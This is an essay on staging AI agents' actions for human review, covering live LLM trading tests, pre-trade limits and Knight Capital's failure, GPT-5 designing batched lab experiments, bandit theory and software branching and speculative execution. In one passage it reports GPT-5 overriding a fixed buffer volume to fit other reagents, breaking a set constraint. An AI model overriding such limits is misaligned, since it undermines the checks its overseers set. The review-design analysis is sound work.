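Suppose N is 100, v is 0.5, u is 0.3 and α is 0.6. A trader who bought ahead of every run of purchases would gain 0.3 ticks per contract on average and pay 0.6, so without a probe the trader is better off not trading. The probe costs 0.6 ticks, or $7.50, and lets the trader buy only when sellers are withdrawing. These purchases earn 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6 ticks on average, or $75. If the follow-up order were limited to 10 contracts, the probe would only break even.

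Watching other people's orders is free but less informative than placing your own. Clark-Joseph compares the problem to a traffic light that turns green as a car arrives. A pedestrian can't tell whether the car triggered the light or the timing of nearby lights made the car arrive then. A driver who has just pulled out of a parking space knows that other lights didn't determine when she arrived, so she learns more. Similarly, if someone else buys and sellers then withdraw, the buyer and the sellers may all be reacting to the same news.

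The data fit this account. The order book's response to a trader's own small orders helped explain that trader's profits on later, larger orders, even after accounting for the response to the latest small order from anyone. It explained little or none of other traders' profits. Clark-Joseph also simulated a simple trading rule with and without this information, to count the bad trades the information would prevent. When the small orders were those of up to 10 contracts, the gain from the information was about 15% larger than the losses on those orders. With a stricter rule, it was over a third larger.

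The records don't show why anyone placed an order, so the purpose is an inference. The simulation also pooled information from all eight traders, which no single trader had. The losses are well measured, but the profit one trader made from probing is less certain.

Staging would make these probes useless, for the same reason as with the note in box 1. A person could approve the trading rule beforehand, but a program would have to apply it because the information soon goes out of date.

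### What recorded prices leave out

A developer could test a trading agent on past data instead of placing live orders. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded order books and trades from Kalshi, an exchange for contracts on events such as tomorrow's temperature. Its simulator charges fees and models how orders fill, whereas a cruder test that uses only past prices lets the agent buy any amount at the recorded price. But the traders in the recording never saw the agent's order, so none of them can withdraw an offer in response.

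This matters most for large orders. Traders usually split a large order into pieces and execute them over minutes or days. The average effect of the whole order on the price roughly follows a square-root rule:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Q is the size of the whole order, V is the market's daily volume, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change), and Y is a constant of around 1. If Y is 1, volatility is 2% and the order is 10% of daily volume, the impact is

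1 × 2% × √0.10 ≈ 0.63%

On a $10 million order, that is about $63,000 if the buyer pays the final price for everything. If the price instead climbs along the same square-root curve during the purchase, the earlier pieces are cheaper and the extra cost is two-thirds as much, about $42,000. A replay of old prices would leave out this cost entirely.

Under this rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) attributes this to few traders being willing to deal close to the current price and more being willing further away. Suppose the volume on offer at a distance x above the current price is k × x. A buyer who takes every offer up to a distance d gets Q = k × d² / 2, so d = √(2Q / k), and the price move grows with the square root of the order's size.

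The same paper reports that the rule holds approximately across many markets, periods and trading styles. Researchers disagree about the details, and the choice changes the bill for the $10 million order:

- **The constant.** *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) used 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found a constant of 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. These values give about $44,000 and $22,000. The data were anonymous, so the researchers had to reconstruct which trades belonged to the same large order.
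- **The exponent.** *Co-impact* (2018) gives a range of 0.4 to 0.7 where the square root has 0.5, which means anything from $80,000 down to $40,000. It also finds that the rule works relatively well only for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of volume, so this example is at the upper edge.
- **The shape of the curve.** *Order flow and price formation* (2021) describes one analysis in which a logarithmic formula fits better, and another in which the impact of small orders is proportional to their size. The Apple study tested logarithmic and proportional formulas and found that the square root fitted better than either.

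Researchers also disagree about what causes the measured impact. If traders tend to buy just before a price would have risen anyway, part of the impact reflects good timing, and it is correct to ignore that part in a replay. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo data that identify individual traders, and its evidence favours the view that the orders themselves move the price.

A small order in a busy market barely moves the price. If an agent buys $1,000 of a share with $10 billion in daily trading, the formula gives a total impact cost of less than one cent. The formula isn't reliable for such small orders, but even a tenfold error would bring the cost to only about six cents. A developer can estimate the cost of such orders with paper trading, which simulates trades at live prices, as long as the simulation includes fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

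Paper trading is less realistic when few people are trading. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that live orders often failed because nobody would trade at the agent's price, while simulated orders always went through. Even in a busy market, a simulated purchase can't make a real seller withdraw, so paper trading can't show the market reaction that Clark-Joseph's traders paid to see.

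### Testing agents with real money

Several groups have let language models trade live. In Alpha Arena, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models worked from numerical data without human intervention. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also gave six models $10,000 each, to trade on Kalshi.

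The largest record comes from Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They ran two fleets of agents that users could configure. The first fleet traded small, volatile cryptocurrencies with users' money, and the second mostly made simulated trades.

| Test | Agents | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season (2025) | 6 | Just over two weeks | Two gained and four lost, from +22% to −59% |
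| Prediction Arena on Kalshi (2026) | 6 | 57 days | All lost, from −16.0% to −30.8% |
| Barton and colleagues, first fleet (2026) | 3,505 | 21 days | 16.2% finished in profit |
| Barton and colleagues, second fleet (2026) | 91 to 117 active at a time | 69 days | In the last four days, 41% of completed trades won, compared with 50% for a sample of the exchange's retail traders |

The Alpha Arena test was too short to separate skill from luck. Suppose an agent has no skill and its account typically moves by 2% a day. After n days, the standard deviation of its total return is about 2% × √n, which is 8% after 16 days. Any return within two standard deviations, between −16% and +16%, would be unremarkable. Detecting a real advantage of 0.1% a day at the same two-standard-deviation threshold would take about 1,600 days. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a longer test of 21 models, lasted 50 trading days.

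Accounts that gain 22% or lose 59% in two weeks evidently move by much more than 2% a day, so luck is harder to rule out. The best of six results probably also includes some good luck. Qwen3 MAX won the first season with $12,231 and GPT-5 came last with $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Grok 4.20 won the next season with an average gain of 12% across four two-week contests, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). GPT-5.1 came second. The models changed between seasons, so the new ranking could reflect better models, different market conditions or chance.

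Prediction Arena's 700 settled positions were far from independent. Between 71% and 97% of each model's positions were in weather markets, so the test mostly measured weather forecasting. An early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later it lost 9% in one session, when several related positions lost money at the same time, and it finished down 20%. The same six models lost an average of only 1.1% over four weeks on Polymarket, another exchange, where they could choose their own markets. One of the six made no trades there.

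Barton and colleagues measured the effect of luck by comparing agents with identical instructions, which ended up about $3,500 apart. In one pair of identical set-ups that ran 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. Positions opened on the same day also share that day's market movements, so treating each as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. The 6,400 closed positions in the second fleet therefore carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

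With this correction, no group of agents in the second fleet was reliably profitable, and an agent's past rank barely predicted its later rank. The fleet lost $217,000 in its first seven weeks and would have lost $148,000 without fees. The paper trades also left out the effect of orders on prices and some of the costs of holding a position, so the results would probably have been worse if all the trades had used real money.

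These tests are reasonable evidence that the agents had no dependable way to make money in these markets, but they can't show which model trades best. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test in share and cryptocurrency markets, found that the choice of agent framework, the software around the model, affected results more than the choice of model.

### Checking every order against limits

The first of Barton and colleagues' fleets made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days. If a person spent 30 seconds reviewing each one, a single day's transactions would take about 119 hours, and prices would have changed before most orders went out.

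Trading firms use software to check each order against advance limits instead. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, has made this compulsory for brokers with direct access to the markets since 2011. Their systems must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit
- orders with a price or size outside set bounds, checked one by one or over a short period
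- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must also have controls for other legal requirements and review the whole system every year. An order that passes the broker's checks goes straight to the market, so the trader or agent still gets a live reply.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading without working limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

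Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. A technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old program. A setting meant for the new code switched the old program on. That program should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but years earlier Knight had moved the function that counted them and had not retested the program.

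Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. The router's next step depended on that reply, and without it the router kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

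The SEC found several missing checks:

- No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
- No firm-wide capital limit could stop new orders automatically. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block could have acted almost immediately.
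- The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades. It sent no alerts, relied on staff to notice a problem, and fell behind when volumes were high.
- Staff had no clear rule for when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it during live trading and removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated the old program there too.
- No second technician checked the installation. Knight's system also sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

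Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What the limits miss

Knight limited the price of some orders to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but the limit didn't cover the 212 orders that caused the loss. Even if it had, the router could have sent any number of mistaken orders within that range, because the limit restricted only their price.

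An agent can also lose money slowly while staying within limits on size and capital. In Prediction Arena, no model could put more than 15% of its account into one market or spend money it didn't have, yet all six lost at least 16% on Kalshi. The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so an agent could still hold several positions that were likely to fail together.

A fixed limit can be too loose in one market and too tight in another. In Barton and colleagues' second fleet, the median position was five times the agent's own money in both calm and volatile markets, so a 20% price fall would lose the agent its whole stake. Exchange rules forced 0.7% of positions to close in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. A cap of five would have allowed the typical position in both, but a cap that fell as volatility rose would have reduced positions in the volatile markets,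 where the risk was higher.

Asking the model to think about the danger of a forced closure didn't solve the problem. Agents that stated how far the price could move before a forced closure had their positions forcibly closed in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't, probably because the more aggressive agents were the ones that stated it. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatic exits, set at a 2% loss and a 4% gain, would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position. Most of the improvement would have come from avoiding very large losses, and the agents still wouldn't have made a profit overall. The exits also work only if the orders reach the market. During one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their intended protective orders.

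Limits on individual accounts can't stop many agents from doing the same thing at once. In the first fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. Suppose 100 agents each buy 0.1% of a market's daily volume, which is within their individual limits. With the earlier figures, the square-root rule gives an impact of 0.06% for each order alone. *Co-impact* finds that when traders act together, the rule applies to their combined order. Here the combined order is 10% of daily volume, so the impact is 0.63%.

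## Laboratory experiments run in rounds

An experiment that takes a day to produce a result leaves time for human review, which is too slow for most trading. Laboratories also tend to run many tests at once and look at the results together. In such a round, the agent chooses all its actions before it sees any of the results, so a reviewer can easily check them as one batch.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a large example of experiments run in rounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots in Boston.

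### Six rounds of protein recipes

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A chemist mixes DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), then adds salts, buffers, amino acids and a source of energy. The ingredients interact, so it is hard to predict which recipe will make the most protein for the money. GPT-5 had to minimize the cost per gram of a standard test protein whose green glow makes the yield easy to measure.

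Each round had four stages:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times each, alongside controls and samples of known concentration.
2. A program checked that the robots could carry out each design with the reagents in stock.
3. The robots mixed the reactions, usually incubated them for 20 hours, and measured the glow.
4. Software returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next round. This took about an hour, according to Scientific American.

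| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no example recipes or earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | GPT-5 had the yields from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | People had begun to stock reagents that GPT-5 suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 had a computer, internet access, a leading team's paper and more detailed data, and people had improved the DNA and lysate |
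| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little changed |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | People selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

These six rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 recipes. The paper lists 29,527 recipes for the same rounds, and elsewhere a total of more than 580 plates and 36,000 recipes, with no explanation for the differences. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger figures.

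In the early rounds, the results file contained only protein yields. From round 4, GPT-5 also received raw measurements, control results, reagent lot numbers, liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times.

Besides loading the machines, people wrote the programs that ran the robots. They also chose the problem, Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World. GPT-5's early notes included criticism of differences of more than 40% between identical reactions, so Ginkgo's staff reformulated some of the stock solutions. The typical variation within a plate then fell to 17%.

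GPT-5's cheapest recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous best of $698. The team calculated the earlier figure from a 2025 paper by Olsen and colleagues, which reported a cost of $1,676 per litre and a yield of 2.4 grams per litre. GPT-5's recipe yielded 27% more protein, 3.04 grams per litre, and its ingredients cost less, at an implied $1,283 or so per litre.

Smith and colleagues used the same unit prices as Olsen and colleagues, but they compared their results with the published ones and did not run a side-by-side test. Ginkgo made its own lysate, and its staff improved the lysate and DNA in the same round that GPT-5 received its new tools and the rival team's paper. Costs fell sharply in that round, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. All the authors have worked for one of the two companies, and Ginkgo sells the improved mix (Ginkgo Bioworks,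 2026). The paper had not been peer reviewed by June, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the earlier record, also objected that the robots ran about 30,000 experiments, whereas his students ran 1,231 by hand. Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) reports in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！* that the objection led Ginkgo to plan a contest from mid-October to the end of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents and human teams would send recipes to the same robots. The contest would help separate the effect of the designs' quality from that of the number of experiments.

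A later result suggests that models may eventually need fewer rounds. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that newer models had designed proteins, rather than recipes for making a known one. Laboratory tests on five targets found evidence that the designs bound to them. Better first designs leave less to correct in later rounds, but laboratory tests were still needed to show which designs worked.

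### Approving a round but not the series

GPT-5 designed all 1,656 recipes for round 2 before the robots dispensed anything, and no recipe depended on the result of another in that round. The lab could therefore have staged the entire round by holding the recipe files for review. The round becomes irreversible when the robots start mixing, because the reagents can't be recovered.

GPT-5 could not have queued round 3 at the same time. In round 6, recipes with no phosphate had very low yields, those with more than 25 millimolar made almost no protein, and those with 5 to 10 millimolar did well. An agent with these results could concentrate its next round on the middle of the range, while one with only a placeholder reply would have to keep guessing how much phosphate to use.

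The later rounds also used reagents that people had ordered because of GPT-5's notes on earlier results. Reviewing the whole series in advance would have meant approving recipes with ingredients the lab didn't yet have.

Approving each round separately is far more practical than approving a plan with branches for every result. Even if the agent sorted each of the 78 recipes on a single plate into only "good" or "bad", the plan would have to cover 2⁷⁸ possible sets of results, or about 3 × 10²³. The last three rounds took two months, about 20 days each, so a one-day review before each round would have made them only about 5% longer.

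### How few rounds can be enough

Because each round needs its own review, it matters how many rounds an agent needs. Mathematicians study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A planner has T trials and can choose one of K options in each. An option's reward varies from trial to trial, but its average is fixed and the planner doesn't know it. Regret measures how much the planner loses, on average, by not choosing the best option every time:

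regret = T × μ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, and μₜ is the average reward of the option chosen in trial t. If the best recipe yields 3 units on average and the planner spends 100 trials on one that yields 2, those trials add 100 to the regret.

In a batched bandit problem, the planner sees results only at the end of each round. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, analysed the case of two options, with clinical trials in mind. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the analysis to many options. With M rounds, the worst-case regret of the best policy grows roughly as

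T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

The case of two rounds shows where this comes from. Suppose the planner divides the first t trials equally between two options whose averages differ by at most 1, and the random variation in each trial is also about 1. These trials can cost up to about t. Afterwards the planner knows the averages to within roughly 1/√t, and may still pick the worse option if the difference is smaller than that. This mistake would cost up to 1/√t in each remaining trial, or about T/√t altogether. A longer first round costs more but makes the mistake less expensive. The two costs are equal when

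t = T / √t, which gives t = T^(2/3)

For T = 36,000, that is about 1,090 trials. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the number of options, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Rounds | Power of T | Approximate regret for T = 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 400 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 270 |
| 6 | 32/63 | 210 |
| A look after every trial | 1/2 | 190 |

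A single round is a fixed plan, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. Checking the results once removes about 97% of that regret, and rounds after the fourth add little. Gao and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to get close to the minimum regret grows only as log log T, where T is the number of trials, so even a very large increase in trials requires few extra rounds.

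With three rounds, the planner should look at the results after about 400 trials and again after about 8,000, then use the best option for the remaining 28,000. Equal rounds of 12,000 would waste too many trials before the first look. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) explains the general principle that no single round should account for most of the regret.

Gao and colleagues also show that choosing the round sizes as results come in has essentially no advantage in the worst case, so an agent's owner could set the review points before the first trial. The policy Gao and colleagues propose is simple enough for the owner to approve at the same time. Each round before the last tests all remaining options equally, then drops those that are clearly worse. The last round uses only the best option.

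Perchet and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with two options. Their policy, using five rounds, had lower regret than a standard method that used about 50 rounds when rewards were normally distributed and there were between 10,000 and 40,000 trials. The standard method generally did better in other settings, so extra rounds can still be worthwhile.

### Where chemistry breaks the assumptions

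The calculation treats the options as unrelated, so a trial of one says nothing about another. That would be disastrous in a search through thousands of recipes. The full formula also multiplies the regret by √K, and if every one of the 36,000 trials tests a different recipe, even a look after every trial gives

√36,000 × √36,000 = 36,000

which is no better than learning nothing. GPT-5 could do better because similar recipes often give similar results, and because it already knew some biochemistry. The theory cannot predict how many rounds that knowledge saves.

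Regret also counts every poor result, which suits a clinical trial, where each one is a patient who got the worse treatment. Ginkgo could accept thousands of poor reactions if it ended up with one excellent recipe. Gao and colleagues treat finding the best option as a separate problem from minimizing regret. In the bandit problem, experimenting in the last round is pointless because the planner will never use what it learns. But Ginkgo could use the winning recipe after the experiments ended, so its last round was as useful as any other.

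Bandit theory also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA and lysate after round 3, so a recipe's earlier yield no longer reliably predicted its later one. Incubation times also varied, from the usual 20 hours to as many as 30 when the lab was busy, and some plates got six hours with shaking instead.

The results must also be independent, but reactions on the same plate share an incubator, a lysate dispense and any mistake in the plate's design. The four copies of a recipe on one plate therefore provide less information than four tests on different days.

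The robots' measurements were also an imperfect guide to how well a recipe would work in larger containers. The $422 recipe did best in 2-millilitre tubes, but of the six finalists it had the lowest yield in the small wells used for the search. Smith and colleagues think the difference is probably due to oxygen and the shape of the liquid's surface. They then used another finalist to make 12 other proteins, and only six yielded enough to see with a standard laboratory method. A lab that wanted one of the other six would probably need more rounds of experiments.

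The theory is good evidence that a few rounds of well-chosen sizes can capture most of the benefit of feedback, but it can't establish that four rounds will be enough for a particular lab. In Ginkgo's lab, the lowest cost per gram was still falling in rounds 5 and 6.

### Reviewing thousands of designs

Reviewing the 7,809 recipes in round 6 at 30 seconds each would take 65 hours, and it would be hard to do well. In the first three rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored the designs, and the team used the scores to choose which to run. The best recipes came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs kept falling in rounds 4 and 5, when the team chose among valid designs at random. Human experts might judge better, but the experiment provides no evidence that anyone can reliably pick the best recipes from a list.

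Checking for mistakes is more promising. The automatic checks covered the plate layout, the controls, the number of copies and the permitted volumes. So many designs failed that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. Even so, two of the 480 plates had serious flaws that people discovered only after running them:

- GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other reagents, so the reactions were larger than the 20 microlitres allowed. The team then added a check for this.
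- GPT-5 made an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well on the plate received only glucose and ribose from the list of variable ingredients. The reactions made no protein.

A reviewer could have caught the second mistake in seconds from a summary of the ingredients on each plate. Checking such summaries would be a better use of time than reading recipes one by one, especially since a bad plate costs little. A full plate holds about 7.7 millilitres of reaction mix, which costs roughly $10 at the winning recipe's price, not counting the plate or the robots' time.

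A design can pass every check on volumes and still be dangerous to run, so hazardous experiments need a different kind of review. In Ginkgo's experiment, people had fixed the DNA, so GPT-5's recipes could change how much of a harmless protein the lab made but not which protein. People also controlled the list of reagents, and bought the ones GPT-5 suggested only if they were commercially available. When limits like these are set in advance, any request to add a reagent or change the DNA is a natural point for a human decision.

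Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warns that AI access to laboratory tools could let untrained people produce dangerous biological agents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that can improve laboratory methods may have implications for biosecurity. A reviewer who sees only one round might approve a small, ordinary-looking change without noticing where the series of experiments is leading. To judge that, the reviewer needs the results of earlier rounds and the purpose of the project.

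### Slow tests, scarce samples and faults

When a test takes months, a one-day review adds little delay, but each extra round adds months. Perchet and colleagues give the example of a study that checks for sexually transmitted infections six months after a treatment. Three rounds would take 1.5 years. The standard method could need as many as 56 rounds, which would take 28 years. The agent should plan each round more carefully when tests are this slow, since it will get few replies.

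Some samples run out before the agent can use what it has learned. If a tissue sample is large enough for 12 tests and the first round uses 10, there is only enough left for two tests to follow up an unexpected result. The agent can buy more of a common reagent, but it can't repeat a biopsy from before a patient's treatment. The reviewer should therefore check how much material a round leaves as well as whether its tests are valid.

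Faults can also require a response before the round ends. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) notes that automated experiments rarely work on the first attempt, partly because of lost samples and failures during execution. Ginkgo's robots took a quick reading of each plate before incubation to confirm that they had added the lysate and the samples of known concentration. The next step depends on this live reply, since there is no point in incubating a plate for 20 hours if the lysate is missing.

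When approving a round, a reviewer can also approve a response to such a fault, such as letting the robots discard a failed plate and repeat it once with the same recipes. If the agent wants to change the recipes, it can queue the new ones for the next round. An overheating incubator or a hazardous spill needs an immediate response, so the equipment has to stop automatically and someone has to be available to deal with the problem. Ginkgo had staff monitoring its laboratory remotely.

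## Software work: replies from copies and predictions

A software team can copy a codebase in moments and let an agent experiment on the copy, whereas a laboratory can't undo a chemical reaction. The agent still needs replies, often hundreds of them, because it can't choose a good fix until it has seen which tests fail. But a test normally gives the same result on the copy as on the original, so the agent can collect all of these replies before it changes the original.

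Suppose a shop's website shows the wrong delivery date for orders placed after midnight. An agent with a copy of the code might work like this:

1. It writes a test that reproduces the fault. The test fails, as it should.
2. It changes the date calculation and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but two older ones now fail.
3. The error messages show that the invoices use the same calculation. The agent adjusts its fix, and every test passes.
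4. It queues the finished change for review.

Step 3 depends on the reply to step 2, so a placeholder reply would have been useless. The copy provides a real reply because it contains everything that determines the result. The reviewer then sees the whole change along with the test results, and can reject it without affecting any customers.

### Trying several fixes at once

An agent can also make several copies and try a different fix in each. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that provides such copies, called branches. The original is read-only while branches exist. BranchFS copies a file only when the agent first changes it in a branch, and it marks deleted files so that the originals don't reappear there. The first branch to succeed, for instance by passing the tests, can commit its changes to the original. BranchFS then invalidates the other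 branches, because they started from a version that is no longer current. Branches can be nested.

Coding agents already use simpler methods, such as saving snapshots of the files they edit, but these can miss files that a shell command adds, for example by installing a package. BranchFS captures those too. In preliminary tests, it created a branch in less than 350 microseconds regardless of the codebase's size and committed small changes in under a millisecond, so this kind of staging adds almost no delay beyond the reviewer's time.

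BranchFS isolates files, and Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would isolate running programs as well. Neither mechanism can take back an email that a program sent from a branch that is later discarded.

### Running ahead in TomasuLLM

Copies also let a runtime start work before the agent asks for it. Coding agents spend much of their time waiting for tests and builds. In SWE-Marathon, a set of very long coding tasks, the average recorded run spent more than two and a half hours (9,315 seconds) in tools. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that uses this waiting time.

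While one command runs, a small model guesses the agent's next command, and another guesses the output of the current one so that the first can guess further ahead. TomasuLLM runs the guessed commands in separate copies of the workspace and records which files they read and change. When the agent issues its next real command, the runtime uses an early result only if it passes four checks:

- The agent issued the same command.
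- Nothing that the command read has changed since.
- The recorded output is intact, ignoring details such as running time.
- The command's own changes still apply.

If an early result is out of date, TomasuLLM's runtime discards it and runs the command normally. In one session, it discarded the result of an early syntax check because the agent had since edited the file. A running server uses the old code until it restarts, so TomasuLLM prepares the copy for a server test but waits for the restart before running the test.

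The runtime was 1.31 times as fast as an ordinary one on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 1.35 times as fast on 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, and 1.27 times as fast on 18 SWE-Marathon tasks, so the tasks took roughly a fifth to a quarter less time. But the guessing used almost as much GPU time as the agent itself.

For staging, accuracy matters more than speed. Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 records from the SWE-Marathon runs and found no wrong result that TomasuLLM had accepted. The paper reports an upper bound of about 0.075% on the error rate. At that rate, an audit of 4,010 independent records would have a 5% chance of finding no errors. The real uncertainty is probably wider, because the records came from only 18 tasks and errors within a task may be related. The team also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after a command had read it, and the runtime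 handled all of them safely. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved an average of 41.7% of tasks with or without TomasuLLM.

I think this is good evidence that a copy can stand in for the original when the runtime can trace everything a command depends on. When it can't, as with network messages or calls to remote services, TomasuLLM doesn't run ahead.

### Software questions that need a live reply

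A copy of the shop's code doesn't include its payment company's computers. The agent can test against a stand-in that imitates the company's replies. But if the company has since changed their format, the stand-in will still return the old one and the tests will pass. Some companies provide a test version of their service, which would show the new format but not whether a particular customer's bank will refuse a payment.

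A new search page might pass every test and then become very slow when 50,000 people use it. The team can measure its speed by replaying yesterday's searches on the copy. But yesterday's customers were responding to the old page, so the replay can't show whether people will buy more with the new one, just as a recorded order book can't show how traders would respond to a new order. To find out, the team has to run a probe by releasing the page to a small share of real customers, such as 1%.

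An agent that fixes a bug in someone else's open-source project needs the opinion of the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. Even if the fix passes every test, she may want it in a different part of the code, or prefer to keep the old behaviour because other programs rely on it. The first submission is easy to stage because the agent can finish the fix on its own copy, but the revision depends on comments the agent gets only after she has read the submission.

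### Guessing a reply while waiting for it

If no copy can supply a reply, a model can try to predict it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) pairs a slow, authoritative source of replies with a fast model that guesses them. Using the guess, the system starts on the next step while it waits, then keeps that work only if it matches what the real reply calls for.

In a support chat, most of the delay comes from the customer, who might take 30 seconds to type a message. In two or three seconds, a fast model can guess that she wants to return something and identify the records the agent will need. The system fetches those records while she is still typing. If the guess was right, the agent can answer almost at once. If she asks about something else, the system ignores those records and fetches the right ones.

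Over a long task, the expected share of time saved is

p / (1 + p) × A / (A + S)

where p is the chance that at least one guess is right, A is the average time for a real reply and S is the average time for a guess. The formula assumes that successive guesses and waiting times are independent and that the times follow a particular random distribution. The first factor is p / (1 + p) because the basic method makes no new guess during a step whose result it has already fetched, so even perfect guesses help with only every other step. In chess, three guesses at the next move included the right one 54.7% of the time. If guessing took a tenth as long as a real move, the formula would give a saving of about 32%. The measured saving was 19.5%, partly because some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought anyway.

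In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the guessing model a record of earlier tasks. The record contains statistics on which action usually follows which, examples of similar situations, and a list of mistakes the model keeps making. After many support conversations, for instance, the model can learn that an agent usually looks up an order after looking up a customer.

Some replies are predictable from the conversation so far, but others depend on things the model cannot see. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the result of a file comparison with the metrics from training a model. If an agent has just copied one file over another, anyone can guess that a comparison will find no differences. But nobody can reliably guess the exact error rate of a newly trained model, because the number doesn't exist until the training has run.

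AOSPEC predicts the output of the file comparison and lets the agent continue, then keeps the continuation only if the real output matches the prediction byte for byte. It also predicts that the agent will start the training run, and starts it early in an isolated copy. It uses the result only if the agent then issues exactly that command and the copy began from the current version of the files.

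AOSPEC also concentrates on slow commands, because 17% of the calls in its training data took up 97% of the tool time. It ranks each possible output by its probability multiplied by the expected waiting time. A guess with a 60% chance of saving two seconds scores 1.2, while one with a 10% chance of saving a minute scores 6 and gets priority, even though it is usually wrong. In replays of recorded terminal tasks, AOSPEC cut total time by an average of 11.8% to 32.5%, with the largest savings when the agent's own model was fastest.

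### How often the guesses are right

The studies score different things, so small differences between these rows mean little.

| Task | What the system guessed | Correct guesses | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Output of the current command | 65% | Yu and colleagues |
| Coding | The agent's next command | 46% | Yu and colleagues |
| Terminal tasks | Exact output of a command | 2.4% before special training, 29.1% after | Chen and colleagues, on AOSPEC |
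| Chess | The next move, with three guesses | 54.7% | Ye and colleagues |
| Household tasks in a text simulator | The simulator's response | 16.3% without memory, 40.0% with it | Li and colleagues |
| Web browsing | The agent's next read-only action | 19.8% without memory, 23.7% with it | Li and colleagues |
| Questions answered from Wikipedia | The next search, with three guesses | Up to 46% | Ye and colleagues |
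| Customer support, retail | The lookups needed after the customer's next message | 22% to 38% | Ye and colleagues |
| Customer support, retail and airline | The agent's next lookup | 12.7% without memory, 19.9% with it | Li and colleagues |

Memory helped most in the household simulator, where the same sequences of actions recur. In customer support, more than six in ten guesses were wrong even in the best result in the table. A different small model raised the last figure to 30.3%.

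These figures probably also overstate how well the models predict customers. Both studies count a guess as correct if it names the right lookup, whatever the customer wrote. For example, the agent fetches the same order whether a customer wants to return a keyboard, exchange it or complain about it, so a model that guesses "return" scores a hit even if she wanted an exchange. Because such steps barely depend on the reply, the hits are much weaker evidence about steps where different replies call for different actions, which are the hard ones to stage.

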